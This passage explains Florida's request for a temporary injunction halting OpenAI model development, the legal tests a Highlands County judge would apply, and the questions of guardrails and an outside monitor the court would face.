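Florida courts normally grant a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff shows that it is likely to win the case, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, that damages would not be an adequate remedy, and that the order would serve the public interest. Irreparable harm is the easier part of Florida's argument, since money cannot undo a catastrophe. Linking the request to the lawsuit is harder, because the state sued mainly over how OpenAI designed and sold ChatGPT. It would have to show why those claims justify halting work on models that Floridians have never used.

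The motion went to a circuit court in Highlands County, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). To grant it in full, a local judge would have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail for a frontier model. The judge could appoint an expert or order OpenAI to pay for an outside monitor, but would have no federal standard to apply and no access to classified tests.

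News coverage through early December reported no ruling on the request. When Florida filed it, OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models. The company ended that pause on its own authority three days later.
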